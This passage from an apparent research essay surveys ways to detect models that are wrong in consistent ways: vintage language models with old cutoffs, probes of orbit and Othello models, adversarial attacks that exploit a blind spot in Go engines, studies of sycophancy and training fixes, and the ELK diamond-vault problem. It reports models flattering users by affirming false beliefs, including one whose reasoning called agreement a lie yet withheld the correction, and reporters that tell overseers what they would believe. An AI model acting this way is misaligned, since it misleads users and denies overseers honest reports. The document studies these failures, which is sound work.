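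*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

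The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports some of talkie's answers. When asked about 2026, talkie described steamships that link London and New York in ten days and a Europe of a billion people. When asked whether a second world war was coming, it answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but added that hatreds lingered in Europe and a spark could set off a war at any moment. That qualification makes the war forecast harder to mark wrong than the steamship prediction. A careful person in 1930 might have given the same forecast, and one war does not refute a forecast that called war unlikely.

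To measure how far a model's picture departs from later history, both teams used the surprise it registers at descriptions of real events. A language model assigns a probability to any text. The measure turns that probability into bits and divides by the length of the text:

bits per byte = −ln P(text) / (ln 2 × length in bytes).

An English letter usually takes one byte. If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise averages 1.2 bits per byte.

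Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 events from the "On This Day" feature of the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprisal rose for events after its cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025 and compared several models on them. The figures below are for the base models, before any chat training.

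| Model | Cutoff | Surprise at earlier events | Surprise at later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | end of 1930 | 1.138 bits per byte | 1.605 bits per byte |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 bits per byte | 1.604 bits per byte |

On a 100-byte description, talkie's increase of 0.467 bits per byte adds about 47 bits, equivalent to halving the text's probability 47 times. A modern Llama model's bits per byte stayed roughly flat across the three centuries, as expected if its training data covered all of them. On the 38 events after its 2023 cutoff, however, the figure rose from 0.855 to 1.214, proportionally as large a jump as talkie's. Ordinary models' pictures of the world are also out of date, though less so than talkie's.

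Surprise is an imperfect sign of false belief, because part of the increase may come from unfamiliar words rather than unexpected events. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918 and found that the largest model's surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for vocabulary from after 1918 than for period vocabulary. Modern Polish models did not show this gap. The measure also depends on which sources the training text includes. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a Chinese model on books that were meant to predate 1840 and scored it on court annals compiled much later. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, but the rise was gradual and began decades before the intended cutoff. When Liu added later court records to the training text of a smaller model, the increase after 1840 shrank from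 33% to 16%. The results for the two versions began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records begin.

Information from after the cutoffs also leaks into the models. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The catalogue dated the whole series by its first year, so a later volume that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 got through the filter. Measured leakage is small. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after the cutoff, the chat version of talkie gave some correct detail beyond the question for 0.9% of events, and the TypewriterLM models did so for at most 0.6%. These figures partly reflect poor recall, since talkie gave such detail for only 53% of events before its cutoff and TypewriterLM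 for about 20%. Measuring a model's surprise may miss leaks altogether. Liu knew of later material in the training books, including at least four whole works, but none of the tests on the model revealed it.

Leaked knowledge of later events could make a vintage model's errors easier to detect. If talkie says that no second world war is coming and then describes the division of Germany, a cross-examiner will find the contradiction without a history book. No published study appears to have run a consistency probe on a vintage model, and neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report one. Luo and colleagues use "temporal consistency" to mean that a model keeps to its cutoff, not that its answers agree with each other. How coherent these models are is therefore still unknown. Their training texts had many authors who disagreed about a great deal, so a model that learned from all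 of them need not have a single picture of 1930.

The nearest evidence comes from ordinary models. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six chat models of up to 9 billion parameters, with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024. They asked who held certain posts or owned certain companies, using facts with dated histories in Wikidata. One Llama model, for example, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Each detection method had to rank facts that had changed since the model's cutoff above facts that had not. Guessing would get the order right 50% of the time. CCS got it right 53% of the time, and a measure of how much repeated answers vary in meaning got it right 54% of the time. A classifier that Elbadry and colleagues trained on dated facts reached 80% to 93%, depending on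 the model.

These scores concern change, which is not quite the same as error, because the models also got some unchanged facts wrong. Still, the models' internal states carried a usable sign that a fact might be out of date, but finding it required dated records. For the large majority of facts that had already changed at least once before the cutoff, a formula that used only how often the post had changed hands scored 71%, well above any of the consistency methods.

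### The model that predicted orbits

A dated picture is wrong about events outside its range, but a model can also predict every event within its range and still be wrong about what causes them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

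Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics or only the shapes of orbits. Their method, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a model generalises when it learns something new from a little data. The tester first picks a theory of the domain, which assigns a state φ(x) to each input x. In the board game Othello, x is the list of moves so far and φ(x) is the resulting board. The tester then invents many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, for instance by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1. A fresh copy of the model trains briefly on each dataset and predicts labels for inputs it hasn't seen. Two scores summarise the predictions:

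R = P(same prediction, given the same state)

D = P(different predictions, given different states)

Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label whatever the dataset, so a model that generalises from boards has a high R. A model that predicts 1 for everything also has a high R, but its D is zero.

Labels and states in the orbital problem are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues used a more general version. The state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and they compared the model with a reference learner that received this state directly. The model often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in quite different states.

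They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five separate samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The reference learner's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

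This probably doesn't count as a coherent error. The dosing model has one wrong rule, and a tester can recover the same exponent from any group of patients. Here the five samples implied five laws that cannot all be true, so comparing them would have exposed a problem even to someone who didn't know Newton's law. The formulas may not describe definite laws either. The value of cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, so that formula makes the force vary by less than a factor of two, whereas the sun's real pull on a kilogram of Mercury is about 6,000 times its pull on a kilogram of Neptune. The program may have found very little pattern in the model's predictions. Vafa and colleagues describe the model as using separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

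The comparison with the reference learner was also somewhat uneven, because the learner received the masses while the model had to infer them. When a sun is far heavier than its planets, a planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the positions may not contain enough information to work out the force. This could account for part of the failure, but it would not explain why the formulas leave out distance.

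In the same study, the Othello models seem closer to having learned a stable wrong rule. Models trained on lists of moves chose legal next moves at least about 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then trained some of them further to reproduce the board. The predicted boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The models tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same moves. Checking only whether moves are legal would never reveal this error, because it gives the same result for the boards the models confuse, but asking which colour has more pieces would distinguish them.

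### The blind spot of the Go engines

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest public Go engine of its time, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. With enough search, KataGo is far stronger than any human.

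Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go engine KataGo. It learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the whole ring. The program won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacking program was otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

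For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate collapsed only one move before the capture. Until then, comparing its estimates from one move to the next would have revealed little wrong. In some games the estimates swung wildly near the end, but this inconsistency appeared only because an opponent had steered the game into those positions.

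Symmetry is an obvious way to test a Go engine's consistency, because rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game, so all eight orientations should get the same evaluation. KataGo partly enforces this when it chooses a move. It runs the network on several rotated or reflected copies of the current board, turns the suggested moves back and averages them. It still lost, so the mistake probably doesn't depend on one particular orientation. This evidence is indirect, because averaging makes the orientations agree without testing whether they would have agreed on their own. No published test appears to compare KataGo's winning estimates for these rings separately for each orientation.

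Other engines made the same mistake. The program trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The same player also beat Leela Zero. A second engine would therefore have been a poor check on the first.

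KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, using a slight variation of the same trick.

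Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly.

- More practice on ring positions did not remove the problem. A newly trained attacker won 56% of games against the KataGo network of May 2024, which examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker had found an unrelated weakness in an earlier network, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
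- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender produced a defender that beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender, won 81% of games against it when it searched 512 positions per move.
- Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way, left the engine open to the same attack.

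*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, notes that after the repairs, attacks on the engines took more computing power to find. But the engines failed to generalise to new rings, which differed from the old ones in ways that people find minor and can easily handle. So the blind spot may not be a single simple rule like the missing exponent.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An engine that plays only against copies of itself rarely reaches positions in which its judgement of rings matters, much as adult records rarely include a patient for whom the exponent matters.

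### Finding where the rules disagree

In the dosing case, we know both the model's rule and the correct one, so we can work out which patients to measure. The ratio of the model's dose to the correct dose is (w/70)^0.25, so the best patients to measure are those furthest from 70 kg. A tester who knows only the model's rule can't calculate this ratio. The easiest alternative is to find out what the training data covered and take measurements outside that range. For the dosing model, that would mean measuring children.

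Wang and colleagues had a more powerful method. Their attacker searched for positions in which KataGo was confident but wrong. It didn't need a correct theory of rings, because the rules of Go determine who won. A similar search over patients would produce unusual cases to test, but each test would require a real blood sample and put a child at risk of a wrong dose.

An intervention can expose a wrong rule only if the rival rules predict different results. Doubling an adult's dose would double the level in the blood under either exponent. Treating a 10 kg child with the model's dose is a better experiment because the predicted levels differ by more than a third. Later events have the same limitation. If next year's patients are all adults of ordinary weight, their results will keep agreeing with the model, even though the patients are new to it. Almost any reliable description of air travel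 after 1950 would contradict talkie's ten-day steamships, but its answer about war would fit either a year of peace in Europe or a year of fighting.

A tester can also check how the model learns from a few new examples. Suppose the tester tells the dosing model that a 70 kg adult needs 200 mg of a second drug that the body handles in the same way as the first, then asks about a 10 kg child. The proportional rule gives 28.6 mg and the correct rule gives 46.5 mg. The answer shows whether the model applies a general rule to new drugs or has only memorised doses for the first one, but it doesn't show which dose is right. Vafa and colleagues could count their model's generalisations as mistakes because Newton's law was already known. In a field without an established theory, the tester would still have to measure the drug level in the child's blood.

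## A model that answers from its user's beliefs

Unlike the dosing model, which gives everyone the same wrong answer, a model that bases its answers on each user's beliefs can be wrong in a different way for each person. The model that agreed with both engineers about the valve is an example. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In pure sycophancy, the model first estimates what the user believes from a remark in the conversation, a stored profile or notes on earlier chats. It then answers other questions as if that belief were true.

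### Two users and one supplement

Maya and Tom each ask a model about a supplement sold as a way to shorten colds. Maya has mentioned that she is fairly sure it works, and Tom that he is fairly sure it doesn't. The model estimates that Maya is 90% confident it works and Tom is 10% confident, and it adopts each user's figure as its own when answering them. Without drawing on either user's beliefs, it also gives a planned trial an 80% chance of finding shorter colds if the supplement works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. It calculates its other answers from these figures.

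| Question | Answer to Maya | Answer to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supplement work? | 90% | 10% |
| Does it fail to work? | 10% | 90% |
| If it works, will the trial find shorter colds? | 80% | 80% |
| If it doesn't work, will the trial find shorter colds? | 5% | 5% |
| Will the trial find shorter colds? | 72.5% | 12.5% |
| Will it work and the trial find shorter colds? | 72% | 8% |
| If the trial finds shorter colds, does it work? | 99.3% | 64% |

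Each column passes every within-context probe. The first two rows add up to 100%. The direct forecast for the trial equals the sum of its cases, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725 for Maya and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125 for Tom. The model never rates "It works and the trial finds shorter colds" as more likely than either half alone. It gives the same numbers under repetition, rewording and cross-examination as long as its estimate of the user's belief doesn't change. Reading the model's internal states within one conversation may not help either, since the "Alice" experiments and the later test with a professor's opinion showed that a search for consistency can pick out somebody's opinion.

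Even comparing the two users can miss the problem. The third and fourth rows are identical, so a tester who asked Maya and Tom only about the trial's reliability would find that they agreed.

### As accurate as its users

If the supplement doesn't work, the model gives Tom a right answer and Maya a wrong one, because it repeats what each of them already believes. Over many yes-or-no questions, its accuracy equals the share of askers who already had the right answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask and 900 of them are right. The table compares this model with one that ignores the user's opinion and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the user is.

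| | 900 users who are right | 100 users who are wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that echoes the user | 900 correct answers | 0 correct answers | 90% |
| Model that ignores the user's opinion | 810 correct answers | 90 correct answers | 90% |

Both models look 90% accurate, but the first never corrects anyone. Real models fall somewhere between the two. If a model takes a share s of its answers from the user, a share u of users are right, and the model's own answers are right with probability a, then

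accuracy = s·u + (1 − s)·a.

Whenever users know more than the model (u > a), the model becomes more accurate by echoing them more often. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see the change as an improvement.

### How training can produce it

A model can learn to echo users from examples that contain no errors. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned small and medium-sized models on arithmetic problems where the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. In the training examples the user was always right and the model always agreed, so "check the arithmetic" and "agree with the user" fit the examples equally well, much as both dosing rules fitted the adult records. When users later proposed wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the models confirmed those too. Africa and Mani dropped the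 runs in which this did not happen.

Human approval can push in the same direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. If people prefer answers that agree with them, agreement scores well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the consequence. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of an answer y changes in proportion to its reward r(y) as follows, where β measures how hard the training pushes:

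P_after(y) ∝ P_before(y) · exp(β·r(y)).

As a simplification, suppose every answer that agrees with Maya scores g points more than every answer that corrects her. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(βg). With βg = 1, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training agrees 54% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time rises to only 2.7%. The shift is largest where the model often gave both kinds of answer before training.

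It is less clear how much people reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, described pairs of answers by 23 features, used these to predict which answer people had preferred, and found that matching the user's beliefs made an answer more likely to be preferred, all else equal. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker preference for agreement when they graded three sets of human comparisons. In the set that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. In a newer set, with raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The gaps were often largest where the user's claim was valid, so the raters had good reason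 to prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that this could still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general, as also seems to have happened with the arithmetic problems.

Training a model to be warm can also contribute to this problem. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a belief.

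Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that approval explains sycophancy. They found that models also revise their answers in response to claims from outside sources, and that they keep deferring to the user when no approval is at stake. On this account, the model treats the user's remark as evidence and gives it far too much weight. However, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models deferred about as much to users who described themselves as beginners as to those who described themselves as experts, although an expert's opinion is better evidence.

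Research on models' internal workings gives some support to the two-step picture. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a few attention heads (components that move information between words) carry the user's opinion forward early in the computation, where it biases the search for an answer. Disabling those heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. So at least in the models they studied, the opinion seems to steer the answer from the start, rather than just prompting a polite adjustment at the end.

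### How strongly current models do this

The standard early test comes from Perez and colleagues (2022). Each item gives a short biography of a user with stated opinions, followed by a multiple-choice question. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) still uses their questions on philosophy, politics and language research, and counts a model as sycophantic when it picks the answer that matches the biography. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so the test measures whether a model repeats its user's views, not whether its answers are wrong.

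*When Truth Is Overridden* tested models from seven families on questions with known answers. A user simply stating a wrong opinion led the models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are less likely to agree with a wrong opinion stated once, but they often come to agree in a longer conversation.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a confidently mistaken user who never gives in. The simulated user asked 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and then made a new argument on each turn, for up to 25 turns. A tested model counted as collapsing only if it asserted the false claim in its own voice.

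| Model | Correct position missing from first reply | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

The collapse figures include the cases in the first column, where the model may not have known the answer. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the last column is closer to a stress test than to everyday use. The first column is better evidence about the pure case. A model that derived everything from its user's beliefs would have accepted most of these false assumptions immediately, but all four models usually corrected them.

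These collapses also differ from Maya's table because the model contradicts itself, so comparing its first reply with its last would expose the change. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. The DeepSeek model's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction that the reply left out. Comparing the reasoning with the reply would catch this, but it wouldn't catch a model that never worked out its own answer, because nothing in the reasoning would conflict with the reply.

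More recent models show the same drift in shorter conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with five user messages each. The share of conversations containing a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that had made a DeepSeek model fail. A system prompt that put accuracy first cut the failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the models were evidently capable of doing better, although the prompt also made their replies colder.

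### Profiles, memories and long chats

Even if Maya never mentions the supplement in today's conversation, a model with a record of what she thinks can still answer from that record, and she has less reason to suspect that it is doing so.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before questions designed to invite agreement. Across 14 models, a profile that matched the person asking raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user. When about 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths and science separated the matching profile from the question, the overall increase shrank to 2.4 points. Without any profile, the maths and science text slightly reduced unwarranted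 agreement, so length alone didn't cause it. Long conversations that revealed something about a user raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points without any profile, even when the conversations came from a different user.

The users in that experiment were invented. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people, who averaged 90 queries each. They then asked several models for personal advice, with and without a memory profile drawn from those chats. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly for GPT-5.1.

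Their second experiment comes closest to testing the two steps separately. Two models explained political topics with and without access to a participant's chats, and the participants rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the model could infer those views correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least roughly correctly for 71% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. With 38 participants the estimates are imprecise, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model first infers the user's belief and then answers from it.

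Memory can also change answers to plain factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poses questions such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, either alone or after a remembered remark that points to the wrong answer. The remark lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of answers matching the remembered mistake from 24.3% to 52.3%. Only that 28-point increase measures the effect of the memory, because the model gave the first 24.3% with no remark to defer to.

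Summarising what a user has said may make a model more sycophantic than giving it the whole record. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with giving the model the earlier chats, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. One possible reason is that this step keeps "believes the supplement works" as a note but drops the doubts Maya expressed around it.

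### Swapping the user

Asking the same question as a different user, a cross-context probe, exposes the supplement model, which answers 90% to Maya and 10% to Tom. If we turn each answer into a plain yes or no, exactly one is wrong, but the probe doesn't show which. Averaging the two gives 50%, which doesn't settle the question, and asking as more users would only show what those users believe.

Swapping the user's stated opinion also prevents false alarms. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that agreed 90% of the time when users said that books are better than films. When the testers reversed the opinion, the model disagreed about as often, which showed a stable preference for books rather than flattery. But the same model agreed with whichever side the user took on questions such as cats or dogs and tea or coffee. It endorsed fewer than 6% of false factual statements.

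The tester has to change the cue the model is using, so reversing Maya's stated opinion may not be enough if her stored profile stays in place. How the user brings up the opinion matters too. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) classified Llama 4 Maverick as sycophantic on 34.2% of topics when users asked for the model's view, and on 94.7% when they argued for their own.

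A model can reason well and still give two users different answers. Suppose the evidence alone puts the chance that the supplement works at 20%, and people are right about such things 90% of the time, whether or not it works. By Bayes' rule, hearing Maya's opinion should raise the 20% to 69%, and hearing Tom's should lower it to about 3%, so a careful reasoner who knew nothing else would answer them differently. *BASIL* (2025) accounts for this by adding a third condition, in which the opinion belongs to someone other than the user. If "my neighbour thinks it works" moves the answer as much as "I think it works", the model may be treating both as evidence. Any further shift for the user's own opinion is deference to the user.

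### Asking without cues, and asking where users are wrong

A tester can instead remove every sign of what the user believes. If the answer to this neutral question is 15%, the model seems to have told Maya what she wanted to hear and given Tom something close to its default answer. But the test only identifies that default, which can also be wrong. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was wrong on more than four in ten of the neutral questions.

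Neutral questions are also hard to write. "Why does this supplement help with colds?" assumes that it does. In *PersistBench* (2026), the questions were objective and nobody pressed the models to agree, yet they repeated biases from stored memories. A neutral test therefore needs a fresh account with memory switched off, as well as careful wording. Even then, a model built to echo its user must answer from some belief, and it might use that of a typical asker.

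The strongest of the three tests uses questions that people often get wrong but whose answers the tester knows. If only 20% of the askers are right, the echoing model's accuracy falls from 90% to 20%. A low score alone does not prove echoing, because a model that learned from human writing may repeat common mistakes. The tester should therefore ask each question twice, once as a user with the right belief and once as a user with the wrong one. A model that merely lacks the knowledge does equally badly both times, while the echoing model gets everything right the first time and everything wrong the second.

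This test can show which answer is wrong because the answer key is based on outside observations, which for the supplement would be trial results. It stops working if everyone who asks and whoever wrote the key share the false belief.

### Training for the same answer

Developers can also build the user swap into training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), they recorded the model's answer to a plain question, added a remark in which the user favoured a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. In activation consistency training (ACT), they instead trained the model's internal states on the question with the remark to match those on the plain question. Neither method needs correct answers as labels.

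The table gives results for BCT on a standard multiple-choice test. ACT did about equally well.

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer, before → after | Accuracy on plain questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The training made the models harder to sway but barely changed their accuracy when nobody tried to sway them. This is expected, because the training target is always the model's own earlier answer. If that answer was wrong, the model learns to give the same wrong answer to everyone.

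Suppose the supplement doesn't work, but the model's neutral answer is an 80% chance that it does. After successful training, Maya and Tom both get an answer of 80%. The user swap no longer finds a difference, and Tom, who used to get the right answer, now gets the wrong one. Among the 1,000 askers, a model with a neutral accuracy of 80% would correct about 80 of the 100 mistaken users, up from none, but would mislead about 180 of the 900 who were right. Its overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. The training would still be worthwhile for people who ask because they might be mistaken, and it would give the model's answers a value independent of the user's opinion.

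Irpan and colleagues say that their methods assume the model already behaves well on plain prompts. Africa and Mani tested what happens when that assumption fails, using the models that had learned to confirm any proposed arithmetic answer. ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0 on average, although the effect of BCT varied considerably between runs. They explain the contrast by noting that their models' answers to plain prompts were often already sycophantic, so the training reinforced the sycophancy.

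A different reward doesn't need a separate plain question. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer the same true-or-false question many times with the user's opinion in the prompt. Each time, the model also predicted how often its other attempts would say "true". The reward is higher for answers that are more common than predicted. If 70% of the attempts say the supplement doesn't work and the typical prediction was 50%, the reward for that answer is ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.34. A second term rewards accurate predictions. Under pressure from the user, the share of answers that flipped fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy could rise that far because the model already leaned towards the right answers. The theory behind the reward concerns what the model believes, so a model that sincerely believed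 in the supplement would be rewarded for recommending it to Tom as well.

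## A model that answers as its evaluators would judge

Swapping users won't expose the model's error if they all share a mistaken belief. Suppose the supplement doesn't work, but Maya, Tom and everyone who evaluates the model's answers during training are sure it does. A model that has learned to give the answers its evaluators would approve of will tell everyone the supplement works.

### The diamond vault

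The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A vault holds a diamond, and an AI system runs the vault's defences, which are too complicated for the owners to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system then searches for a plan whose predicted video the owners would like.

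Some plans produce a video of a safe diamond by keeping the diamond safe, while others produce the same video by replacing the diamond with a fake or making the camera show a false picture. The predictor has to account for this tampering to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it contains the information the owners want. They train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and they hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

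Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into words. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the video and the plan from the predictor's state, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

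| What happened | What the video shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | The diamond | Yes | No |

The training examples cover only the first two rows, because the owners would label cases in the third row wrongly. If they include some of those cases anyway, the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores higher than the honest reporter.

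When every label is right, the result depends on which reporter is easier for the training process to find. A human simulator needs a description of how people reason, which stays the same size however large the predictor is. A direct translator needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, which might keep growing as the predictor becomes larger and stranger. Penalising complicated reporters could therefore favour the direct translator when the predictor is small but the human simulator when it is large. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is, but they want a training method that works in the worst case, so the possibility is enough to count as a problem.

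The human simulator passes within-context probes because its answers, like the dosing model's, could all be true together. A sensible person who watches the faked video will believe that the diamond is there, that nobody took it and that the camera works.

### Comparing answers across many videos

Comparing answers across videos might expose a human simulator, because it works out its answers one video at a time. Suppose a thief hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up in one attempt, half a second in the next, then a quarter, until it goes up between two camera frames. A direct translator reports a theft every time, but a human simulator abruptly switches to reporting that the diamond is safe once the screen goes up too fast to see, although almost nothing in the vault has changed since the previous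 attempt.

This example appears in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals for making a model report what it knows. A tester could penalise reporters for such jumps, but would first have to define when two situations are nearly the same. Judging similarity by comparing the predictor's internal states may not work. If the predictor stores facts in something like sentences, a tiny change, such as adding "not", can represent a large change in the world, and an honest reporter's answers would then jump too.

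Christiano and colleagues describe a different check in detail. A thief will take the diamond unless the system stops the theft. The camera shows a safe diamond if the system succeeds, or if tampering hides the theft. Some plans have a feature X that looks harmless, such as reading one location in the computer's memory over and over, but which actually helps to corrupt the camera's picture. The owners can see that a plan has this feature but don't know what it does. For plans with feature X, the owners and the predictor would give these probabilities:

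| | Owners | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering hides what happens | 1% | 49% |
| The system stops the theft | 1% | 1% |
| The diamond looks safe on camera | 2% | 50% |

Half of these plans produce a video of a safe diamond. If the reporter is a human simulator, it judges each such video as the owner would, considering tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Averaged over all the plans, it therefore gives each a probability of 25%. It almost never reports both, because the simulated owner reasons backwards from the video to its cause, and either event alone would explain the video. If the two events were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time (25% of 25%).

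A direct translator gives the two events probabilities of 49% and 1%, and gives both happening together about 0.5%, which is 49% of 1%. The events might not be fully independent, since the system may not have the resources for both, but the human simulator would still make them look more negatively correlated than the translator would. A tester who penalises this pattern favours the direct translator without needing to know whether the diamond was safe in any single case.

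### Learning to look consistent

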